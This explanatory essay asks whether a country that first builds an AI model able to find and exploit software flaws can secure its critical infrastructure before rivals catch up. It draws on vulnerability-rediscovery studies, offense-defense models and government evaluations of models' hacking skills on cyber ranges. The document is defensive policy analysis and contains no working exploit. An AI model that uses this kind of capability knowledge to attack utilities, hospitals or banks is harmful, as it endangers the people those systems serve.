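# Does a lead in AI hacking capability let a country secure its critical infrastructure first?

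## What is the claim, and who makes it?

If a country's own AI developer is the first to build a model that finds and exploits software flaws at scale, the country has the tool before its rivals do. Its government, software companies and infrastructure operators can use that time to find and fix their own flaws, so that rivals who later build the same tool find fewer ways in.

Most of the debate since April 2026 concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking to release openly, and gave about 50 selected organisations access so they could check their own software. Most writers have China in mind as the rival. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger a country's safety or economy, such as power, water, hospitals, telecoms and banking. These systems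 all run on software, which always contains mistakes.

### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

In an invented example, a company sells a program that lets engineers at a water utility watch and control the pumps from their office. Years ago, one of the company's programmers made a mistake in the login screen, so the program skips the password check when someone types a user name longer than 255 characters. This is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. This flaw does no harm while nobody knows about it.

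On day 1, somebody finds the flaw and writes an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to gain access or cause damage. This exploit is twenty lines of code that send an overlong name and bring up the pump controls. At this point the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that no fix exists because the software's maker does not know of the flaw or has not yet repaired it.

A spy or a criminal would now keep quiet and use the exploit. A friendly finder tells the company and later the public, which is called disclosure. The company reproduces the fault, corrects the login code and tests the new version. On day 40 it publishes the new version as a patch, or fix, with a notice that gives the flaw's number in the international CVE register. Publication turns the zero-day into a known flaw, or n-day.

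The water utility's pumps still run on the old version of the program, and anyone who reads the notice knows where to look for the flaw. The program is part of the utility's operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. To install the new version, someone has to switch the pumps to manual control and check that it works with a controller from the 1990s. The utility employs one engineer who can do this, and she doesn't get to it until day 200, so the patch doesn't protect the water supply before then. Other utilities, some of them in the rival country, run the same program and also install the patch late or never.

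### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following, or all but the last, depending on what its defender means by an advantage.

1. A developer in the country reaches the capability before any developer in a rival country. The country is then the first mover, and the time until a rival reaches the same capability is its lead.
2. The first mover's model finds the flaws that a rival's model would find. The share of the rival's future finds that the first mover already has is the overlap. If two models tend to turn up different flaws, the first mover can repair a great deal and still leave open what the rival will discover.
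3. Software makers write the fixes, and the operators of infrastructure install them, before the lead runs out.
4. The state and the developer use the lead for repair. The developer puts the model into the hands of people who can fix things, and the state does not sit on the flaws in order to spy or attack with them.
5. Rivals do not gain as much from the same fixes.

Each of the first four depends on the one before it, so a country that fails at any of them loses most of the benefit. In the invented case, a rival that catches up on day 150 can still exploit the flaw in the pumps, even though the first mover found it and reported it at once, and a patch was published within six weeks.

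### Three meanings of "advantage"

People who say that a lead gives a country an advantage may be making one of three comparisons, and evidence that would settle one does not settle the others.

They may mean that the country ends up safer than it was before anyone had the model. That is hard to achieve, because the country used to be partly protected by how few people had the skill to find its existing flaws. It loses that protection once a rival has the model too. A country could repair thousands of flaws during its lead and still face more danger at the end of it than at the start.

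A more modest claim is that the country is safer than it would have been if its rival had gained the capability first. This can be true even if repairs are slow, because otherwise the country would have faced an attacker with a capability it lacked. But the claim depends on a guess about what the rival would have done with the lead.

Or they may mean that the country is safer relative to its rival, which depends on who gains from the fixes. Much of the software is the same everywhere. When the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, publish a patch, a hospital in Shanghai can install it as easily as one in Chicago. Both are then safer, and the gap between them is unchanged. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* (2026), however, argues that Chinese and Russian companies, which have no early access to the model, will stay exposed to hackers with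 Mythos-level tools unless they buy more of their software from firms inside the American programme.

A government that cares most about its position relative to the rival also has a reason to keep some flaws secret, because a published fix protects the rival's systems as well as its own. This weakens the premise that the government will use its lead to make repairs.

### Who argues for it

Anthropic at first made the case for defenders in general more than for any one country. In its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. OpenBSD has a reputation for security and is used to run firewalls. Anthropic warned that such capabilities would soon spread,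 perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. So it gave some organisations early access, meaning use of a restricted model before comparable models are widely available. These were 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also committed $4 million in donations to open-source security and up to $100 million in usage credits.

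Anthropic wrote that the aim was "a durable advantage" for defenders. Its statement discusses nations mainly towards the end, where the company wrote that the arrival of these capabilities is one more reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Anthropic also wrote that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI capabilities were likely to advance substantially within a few months, and it did not resolve this difficulty.

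Some who accept the reasoning object to the choice of partners. HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* (2026) agrees that defenders need the capability before adversaries get it, but points out that the launch partners were all American and included none of the federal agencies legally responsible for particular infrastructure sectors. Those agencies are the main federal route to the small operators who most need help.

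Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former official of the US National Security Council, applied the argument to countries in *China's own Mythos is coming* (Financial Times, 24 April 2026). He wrote that a defender who deploys a superior model first can find and patch flaws before an adversary exploits them. He put China's best models about seven months behind, perhaps slightly more, and concluded that the United States had seven months to harden its "entire digital infrastructure". Counted from the article's date, that period ended in late November. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the time available at six to 12 months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*.

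McGuire also wanted to extend the lead. He thought it could grow to 18 months or more if Washington stopped all exports of AI chips to China, along with chipmaking equipment, rented computing and access to American models. Each extra month, he argued, would mean "another bank, another hospital, another power grid secured". That would require repairs to continue at a steady rate for as long as the lead lasts, which may not happen. A water utility with no engineer to spare is no better off in month 18 than in month seven. McGuire concedes that one round of repairs is not enough, because defences need updating with every new model.

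Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, make a more conditional version of the claim. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), they write that AI will not automatically favour defenders, and that the lead helps only if government and industry act quickly to use it. They expect the slowest progress in open-source projects, small businesses, power plants and water utilities, which often lack "money, urgency, and technical expertise". They want Congress to require repairs, or at least reward them, and to pay for them where operators cannot. They also argue that the government should not hoard any of the zero-days it finds when reviewing new models before release, because a competitor could find the same ones within months. They write that a "several-month lead should be devoted to correcting vulnerabilities."

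Kuntz and Williams are less sure than McGuire that the United States has a lead to use. They write that most assessments suggest China either already has comparable capabilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. Another CSIS publication, *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States in Cyberspace*, mentions suggestions that China may have built its own version of Mythos a few years ago. If so, the United States was never the first mover. Most of Kuntz and Williams's recommendations would still make sense, because a utility benefits from fixing a vulnerability no matter who found it first, but the argument for valuing the lead would no longer hold.

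Anthropic returned to the subject on 14 May with *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China. *2028* argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview before an American one did, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to push further into American infrastructure. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He grants the claim "some validity" because China has rules on reporting vulnerabilities that might oblige a lab to share such capabilities with the state first. But the rules are vague about whom they cover, and Ding is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. He also rejects Anthropic's view that a government can deploy a new AI capability within weeks, citing his earlier research, which found that electricity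 took decades to change armies. If he is right about the pace, however, slow adoption would delay American efforts to secure infrastructure as much as Chinese efforts to hack it.

The US government has adopted the idea as policy. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The order also sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive early access.

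### The main objections

- The lead is too short: Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of 2026, as ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* relates.
- Installation is too slow: operators of power plants and water systems often leave them without updates for years, because a change may break connections with other equipment or set off a chain of failures, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks told Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* (2026).
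- The capability spreads: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in Fortune (2026) that open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, could become more dangerous than restricted ones like Mythos.
- Governments hoard flaws: American security agencies have at times kept zero-days for intelligence work, as CSIS's Kuntz and Williams acknowledge, and every flaw an agency keeps stays open at home too.

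### Events of 2026

- **March:** The US Defense Department designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk". President Trump has already directed federal agencies to stop using its technology.
- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, its early-access programme.
- **2 June:** Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations, as it announces in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On the same day Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
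- **22 June:** The heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urge company boards to act in months, not years, according to Aspen Digital.
- **July:** The White House (2026) launches Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws and coordinates their repair.
- **September:** China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, names Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure, as reported by Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.
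- **6 October:** Anthropic opens a wider scheme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply, and moves the Glasswing members into it.
- **4 December:** The New York Times reports that China-linked hackers were probably behind recent breaches of CIA and FBI systems. American officials believe the hackers likely used Artex, a defensive AI tool adapted for attack, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026).

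## When does finding flaws first make a country safer?

Whether a first mover and its rival find the same flaws depends partly on how many there are. If the program that runs a utility's pumps has 20 serious flaws and the first mover fixes 15, its rival has only five left to find. But if the program has 20,000, the rival will still find mostly new ones even after the first mover fixes 1,500.

### Are flaws few or endless?

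Security specialists have argued for years about how common flaws are. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, cites two views from 2014. Dan Geer held that flaws are sparse enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them. Bruce Schneier held that they are plentiful, in which case two searchers will seldom find the same one.

Counting flaws has not settled the argument. Ablon and Bogart give estimates of three to 20 mistakes per 1,000 lines of code, and 10 to 100 times fewer after a thorough review, but most mistakes are no use to an attacker. An earlier study of the operating system OpenBSD found at most 0.033 reported flaws per 1,000 lines, but that count leaves out any flaws nobody had reported. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

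When two searchers rarely find the same flaw, the supply of flaws may be huge, or the flaws may just be hard to find. In a 2015 simulation that Ablon and Bogart cite, two searchers found the same flaw 9% of the time in software that nobody had tested for security, and 0.08% of the time in more secure software. The likely reason is that testing removes the easy flaws, which everyone finds, and leaves those that take luck or unusual skill to find. A country with a model much better than people at finding obscure flaws could remove nearly all of them from a well-tested program, but it would barely reduce an endless supply.

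### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure this. Ablon and Bogart obtained the records of a private group, which they call BUSBY, that finds zero-days and writes exploits for them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and the researchers checked which of the underlying flaws outsiders had since found and made public. They then calculated how much of the stockpile outsiders would have found if its owner regularly removed exploits whose flaws had become public. The median share found between removals was 5.76% when the owner removed them yearly and 0.87% when the owner did so every 90 days. Over the full 14 years, the share was about 40%. They estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public, although a quarter lasted no more than 18 months.

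This is close to the first mover's problem, with BUSBY as the rival and the world's other researchers as the defenders, who found about one in 17 of the rival's flaws in a year. But that figure probably understates the overlap that a first mover could achieve, because BUSBY collected only flaws that were still secret. Any flaw that defenders had repaired before BUSBY looked never entered the stockpile, and a first mover hopes to make many such early repairs.

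In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public records instead. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four pieces of software and counted how many a second, independent party had also reported.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
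| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat finds came within a month of the first report. Some people still quote the higher range of 15% to 20% a year, which comes from the study's first version and appears in The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The revised version, three months later, gave lower figures for the study's two browsers because it excluded, among other things, duplicates generated by Google's own testing software.

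Even the revised rediscovery rates are probably too low. Once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so later rediscoveries aren't counted. Record-keeping is also patchy. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. Less serious flaws also seem to be rediscovered more often. At Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes for finding flaws, the rate was 16.9% for the most severe class and 28.1% for the next.

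The two studies' figures may differ because Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw to its maker, while Ablon and Bogart compared a secretive professional group with the public. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws and use different methods. For example, automated testing that feeds a program junk input until it crashes often finds different flaws than a person reading the code. A foreign intelligence service is probably more like BUSBY than like a volunteer who reports bugs in Chrome, so the lower figure may be the better guide to overlap between states.

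### Do AI models find the same flaws?

Both studies describe people, who have limited hours and choose where to look. AI models may overlap more in the flaws they find, because they learn from much of the same public code. Ablon and Bogart also note that searchers who use the same techniques can find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) suggested that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, and calculated that this would favour the defender.

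How thoroughly the first mover searches matters as well as how similar the two models are. If the first mover has found 60% of the flaws in a program, each flaw that a rival finds by searching at random has a 60% chance of being one the first mover already knows, even if the two models have nothing in common. People rarely search a large program so completely, but a model that can run in thousands of copies might.

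On the other hand, models from different developers can approach the same target in different ways. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (April 2026), Lebovic tested two open-weight models on ten practice targets, including a mock bank, a camera and an online shop. A model got a perfect score on a target if it found and exploited the flaw without help. DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse overall than GLM 5.1 but better on some targets. When Lebovic counted only the better result on each target, the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7, then one of the strongest models on general sale. Pairing them doubled the computing allowed per target, but it was still cheap. A full run of DeepSeek v4 Pro cost $3.57, compared with $129.24 for Opus 4.7.

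This is weak evidence about how much the flaws found by different models overlap. The test used ten practice targets rather than a real program such as an operating system, and it measured whether a model could break into a target, not which of many flaws it would report. A better experiment would run two developers' models over the same real program and compare the lists. Still, the result suggests that a stronger model doesn't find everything a weaker one does. It also suggests a cheap remedy, since a first mover can run its rivals' open-weight models over its own software too.

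One of the main theoretical arguments for a lead relies on something like the idea that the stronger model will find the weaker one's flaws. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from the falling cost of training. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more developers can afford any given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. At the same time, the developers with the largest budgets can reach a higher level than before, which it calls the performance effect.

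The developers that spend the most reach each dangerous capability first, and others reach it later. By the time a smaller developer has a model that finds flaws, the leader has a better one. Pilz and colleagues argue that leaders could use this interval for defence, for example with security tools that find flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

Pilz and colleagues also list conditions under which the argument fails. The leader may publish its model's parameters, or a spy may steal them. In some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that even a better model doesn't help. Performance may also have a ceiling. If a model can already find nearly every flaw in a program, a better one adds little, and followers catch up. The leader would then be ahead only in how many copies it can afford to run. The paper is about companies, and a country gets the benefit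 only if the leading company is its own and cooperates.

### Why more searching helps attackers first and defenders later

Suppose now that both sides get better at finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked who gains, using a deliberately simple model. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random and independently of the other. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

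**A × (N − D) / N**

Suppose a system has ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker has on average 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 usable flaws, meaning ones the defender has missed. If each side finds five, the attacker has 2.5. The number falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if each finds all ten. Equal progress therefore helps the attacker up to the halfway point and the defender after that. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so each improvement gives the attacker new openings. Later the defender has found most of the flaws, so few are left for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with a border wall, which is far more than twice as useful when it covers the whole border as when it covers half, because an attacker can go to the gap.

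The same formula shows how much a lead could help. If the defender has already found eight of the ten flaws before a rival starts searching and finds two, the rival has 0.4 usable flaws on average instead of 1.6. A lead helps less when there are many more flaws than the defender can find. If there are 10,000 and the defender has found 1,000, nine-tenths of what the rival discovers is still usable on average. In 2005, the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued, as Garfinkel and Dafoe recount, that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a flaw that defenders have found, so finding and fixing flaws does little to stop them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, his conclusion holds when both sides search little, but not when they search a lot.

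*Tipping the Scales* (2025) points out that the most capable AI systems need a great deal of computing each time they run. Defenders may be unable to pay to run the best model on everything they own, while an attacker can still afford to run it on one part. Early access and donated computing, such as Anthropic's usage credits, help with this cost only for the defenders who receive them.

Whether the attacker or the defender wins also depends on more than flaws. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from the literature that favour the defender and nine that favour the attacker. The rows below do not pair each argument with its counterargument.

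| In the defender's favour | In the attacker's favour |
|---|---|
| Defenders decide how their networks look | Attackers need only one success |
| Defenders can build systems that withstand and recover from attacks | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can put resources in place locally | Attackers choose their goals |
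| Attackers must get through every defence | Targets are easy to find |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defenders have to keep systems running reliably |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attackers risk escalating a conflict | The same weaknesses recur across many systems |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Systems depend on one another, so failures can spread |

Lohn examined how better AI would change each argument and concluded that it will strengthen some, weaken others and leave some unchanged. Two of the attacker's advantages directly affect whether a lead is useful. A model that finds flaws quickly does not shorten a utility's approval process or make it safe to switch off the pumps for an update.

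### Adding the time that repairs take

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice it stays open until someone writes a fix and someone else installs it. In the week that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* asked how much people could clean up with months of private access, and what would never get fixed. A simple formula shows how the answers combine. It is this text's own illustration, not a published result:

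**share of the rival's finds neutralised = o × f × (1 − 2^(−(L − t)/h))**

- **o** is the overlap, the share of the rival's finds that the first mover has already found.
- **f** is the share of those flaws for which somebody writes a fix.
- **L** is the lead, in months.
- **t** is the time it takes to find a flaw and publish a fix, in months.
- **h** is the time in which half of the affected systems install a fix, in months.

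The expression in brackets is the share of systems that have installed the fix by the time the rival catches up. If h is one month, half the systems have the fix after one month, three-quarters after two and seven-eighths after three. If the lead is shorter than t, no fix arrives in time and the result is zero.

For illustration, let o be 0.6, f be 0.7 and t be three months. The first mover can then neutralise at most 42% of the rival's finds (0.6 × 0.7), however long its lead. A six-month lead leaves three months for installation. If h is one month, 87.5% of systems have the fix by the end of the lead, and the first mover neutralises about 37% of the rival's finds. If h is 24 months, only about 8% of systems have the fix by then, and the first mover neutralises about 3.5%.

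| Half of systems install a fix within | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months | Lead of 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 37% | 42% | 42% |
| 24 months | 3.5% | 10% | 15% |

These percentages are averages across flaws and machines. A result of 10% means that a typical flaw in the rival's collection fails on a tenth of the machines, not that a tenth of the flaws have stopped working everywhere.

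When owners install fixes quickly, as happens with web browsers that update themselves, a longer lead soon stops helping. Doubling it from six months to 12 adds only five percentage points, and another six months adds almost nothing. Even a long lead can't protect the country against the 58% of its rival's finds that it missed or that nobody fixed. It would gain more from searching with several different models, or from paying people to write fixes. If every flaw it found got a fix, the most it could protect against would rise from 42% to 60% of the rival's finds.

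When installation is slow, a longer lead increases the share neutralised, but that share starts very low. Even the 18 months that McGuire hopes to gain through export controls would neutralise only about 15%. Cutting h from 24 months to 12 would raise the result for a 12-month lead from 10% to 17%. The country would have to slow its rival enough to extend the lead to 21 months to get the same improvement. For power and water, the formula suggests that funding engineers and maintenance could help as much as substantially delaying the rival.

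These results depend on the assumed values, and 0.6 is a generous guess for the overlap. It is about ten times the yearly rate that Ablon and Bogart measured and almost five times the overall rate in Herr and colleagues' data. At Ablon and Bogart's rate of 5.76%, a country with a 12-month lead that installs fixes quickly would neutralise only about 4% of the flaws its rival finds. The case for a lead therefore depends on AI models finding the same flaws far more often than people have, or searching far more completely.

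The formula also assumes that the first mover finds and fixes every flaw at once, but some fixes arrive in a week and others after the rival has caught up. It keeps the installation rate constant until nearly everyone has the fix, although some owners never install it. It also leaves out flaws that will never be fixed because nobody maintains the software any more. Ablon and Bogart call these flaws "immortal", and they made up 6.3% of BUSBY's exploits. The share may well be larger in old industrial equipment.

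### One remaining flaw may be enough

An attacker may need only one working flaw to get in. Suppose a rival knows of ten flaws, any one of which would get it into a hospital's network, and the hospital has a 90% chance of having removed each one. If those chances are independent, the hospital has removed all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), and the attacker still has a way in the other 65% of the time. To have a 90% chance of removing all ten, the hospital would need about a 99% chance of removing each one.

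If each flaw has a 42% chance of being gone, the best figure in the table above, the chance that all ten are gone is about one in 6,000. So a country could neutralise two-fifths of the flaws its rival finds and hardly change whether the rival can get into a particular target.

Assuming that each fix is installed independently makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Whether a hospital has installed one fix is a good predictor of whether it has installed the next. A bank with a good security team may have removed all ten flaws, while a small utility has removed none. If every organisation installed either all ten fixes or none, the chance of having removed every flaw would be 90% instead of 35%. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between, which means that a lead mostly benefits organisations that were already well run.

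### The reply from layered defence

The usual answer is that a single flaw is rarely enough to complete an attack. Someone who gets through a hospital's firewall may still need a password, permission to reach other machines and a way past the software that detects unusual behaviour. Each obstacle gives defenders another chance to stop the attack.

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, worked out how far this helps when AI can launch huge numbers of attacks, each different from the others. That is a realistic worry: *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that most stages of an attack used to need skilled people, and that AI could remove this limit. In Lohn's simplest case an attack succeeds only if every defence fails. When the chance of a breach is small, it is roughly

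**number of attempts × (chance that one defence fails)^(number of defences)**

The number of defences is an exponent in the formula for the chance of a breach, so adding a few has a large effect. With ten weak defences, each of which fails 43% of the time, five attempts have about a one in 1,000 chance of causing a breach. By the same formula, 25 such defences would keep the chance below that level against a million attempts, 200,000 times as many.

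This assumes that a failed attack teaches the attacker nothing. Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so a defence stays broken once they have beaten it. In the extreme case, where every defence stops the first attempt and fails on the second, ten defences hold out for only 20 attempts. The defender then has to notice the attacker before the last defence falls. In one of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being noticed. The chance that at least one attacker gets through is just under 5%. Doubling either the number of defences or the chance of noticing an attempt reduces it to about one in 100 million.

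Unlike fixes, layers of defense can stop an attack through a flaw that the first mover never found. A country that doubts that its models will find the same flaws as its rival's models could use part of its lead to separate networks and watch them more closely. Ablon and Bogart similarly suggested in 2017 that defenders assume someone has already broken in and design their systems to contain the damage.

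But Lohn's numbers depend on the defences failing independently, and he calls his models simplifications. If the firewall, the password system and the monitoring software all run on the same operating system, one flaw in it may defeat all of them. Some systems, such as public websites, have few layers. Layers also cost money, slow people down and produce alerts that somebody has to read. The water utility with one engineer is unlikely to have 15 defences, or someone always on duty to notice an attack partway through them.

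### New code brings new flaws

Programmers keep introducing new flaws, which the discussion so far has ignored. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their basic model that no new flaws appear, but they add that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. Fixes can add flaws too, because they are new code. According to the security blog Shostack + Friends, every change to a program has some chance of introducing a problem, and the finding of flaws is speeding up much faster than the fixing.

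Changes can remove flaws by accident, too. About 10% of BUSBY's exploits stopped working on current versions because programmers had rewritten the code for other reasons, apparently without knowing it had a flaw. Changes can also make harmless flaws exploitable. Ablon and Bogart describe a flaw that was harmless in the 32-bit version of a system but exploitable in the 64-bit version that came out later.

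So a single round of repairs loses its value as software changes, and a first mover has to keep searching. A lasting lead would help more here than a temporary one. The maker of a program sees new code before any attacker does and can search it before release. Firefox's developers already catch many flaws this way, in test versions that come out every night, and fix them before most users receive the code. If the maker also has a better model than its rivals, fewer flaws should reach the public, and nobody has to install a fix for a flaw that never shipped. Searching new code before release doesn't help with equipment already in use, such as the 1990s controller that runs the utility's pumps.

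## How far behind are the rivals?

The examples so far assumed a lead of six, 12 or 18 months. Several groups have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones at hacking, and most of their figures for 2026 lie between four and seven months. If it takes three months to find a flaw and publish a fix, as in the formula above, a four-month lead leaves operators one month to install the fix, and a seven-month lead leaves them four. With fast installation and the other values from that example, the country neutralises 21% of its rival's finds with the shorter lead and 39% with the longer one.

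### Counting the months

To estimate a lead, researchers take a later model, find the first leading model that scored as well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to general ability. The best open-weight model on his scale was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It equalled Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag is shortest on release day and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

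Most studies compare closed American models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight ones. This gives a rough idea of China's position, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about three months behind China's Kimi.

### The tests

Much of the evidence on hacking comes from a British government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring one skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest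 require ten years in the field. A model gets five attempts at each task.

The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to take over without help. In "The Last Ones", the model starts inside a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It usually gives a model ten attempts and reports the average number of steps completed and how often the model completes all 32.

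ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can write exploits for 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model receives a description of each flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It scores points for each stage of the exploit, from crashing the program to running any code, which an attacker needs to take over the target.

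The research organisation Epoch AI combines about 15 such tests into one score, which lets it compare models that did not all take the same tests. Most of the tests measure how well a model writes exploits, and only one deals purely with defence, according to its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

### Mythos Preview and its first competitor

In April Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A year earlier no model could do any of them. It was also the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes operational technology, but it got stuck on the office computers, so the result is weak evidence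 on whether it could attack industrial equipment.

Anthropic expected that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model similar to Mythos Preview. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and did better than Mythos Preview on some narrower tasks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

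The comparison made OpenAI look closer to Anthropic than it was. Epoch AI points out that some of the early tests used the weaker of two versions of Mythos Preview. The members of Project Glasswing had the stronger one. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. On Epoch AI's index, the stronger Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

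OpenAI is also American, so GPT-5.5 did not shorten the US lead over China. Like Anthropic, OpenAI gave the least restricted versions of its model only to defenders it had vetted.

Epoch AI concluded that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was clearly much better than its predecessors at writing exploits, but that the evidence of improvement at finding flaws was weaker. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was giving away computing at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them as much. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked the code with several other AI tools.

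The argument for a lead depends on finding flaws before the rival does, but researchers have mostly measured other skills. The best models have more or less mastered every public test of finding flaws in source code that Epoch AI knows of. If older and cheaper models were already good at this, China may never have been far behind in finding flaws, only in turning them into attacks. A model that writes good exploits still helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and worth fixing first.

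### Chinese models catch up with April

Earlier Chinese models were well behind. In CAISI's tests on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind the best closed ones.

By July 2026, AISI's estimate of the gap had fallen to four to seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. It did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the strongest American models at hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June) matched Opus 4.6 (February) on the narrow tasks but matched only Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on The Last Ones. CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

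All these matches were with American models from before April. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

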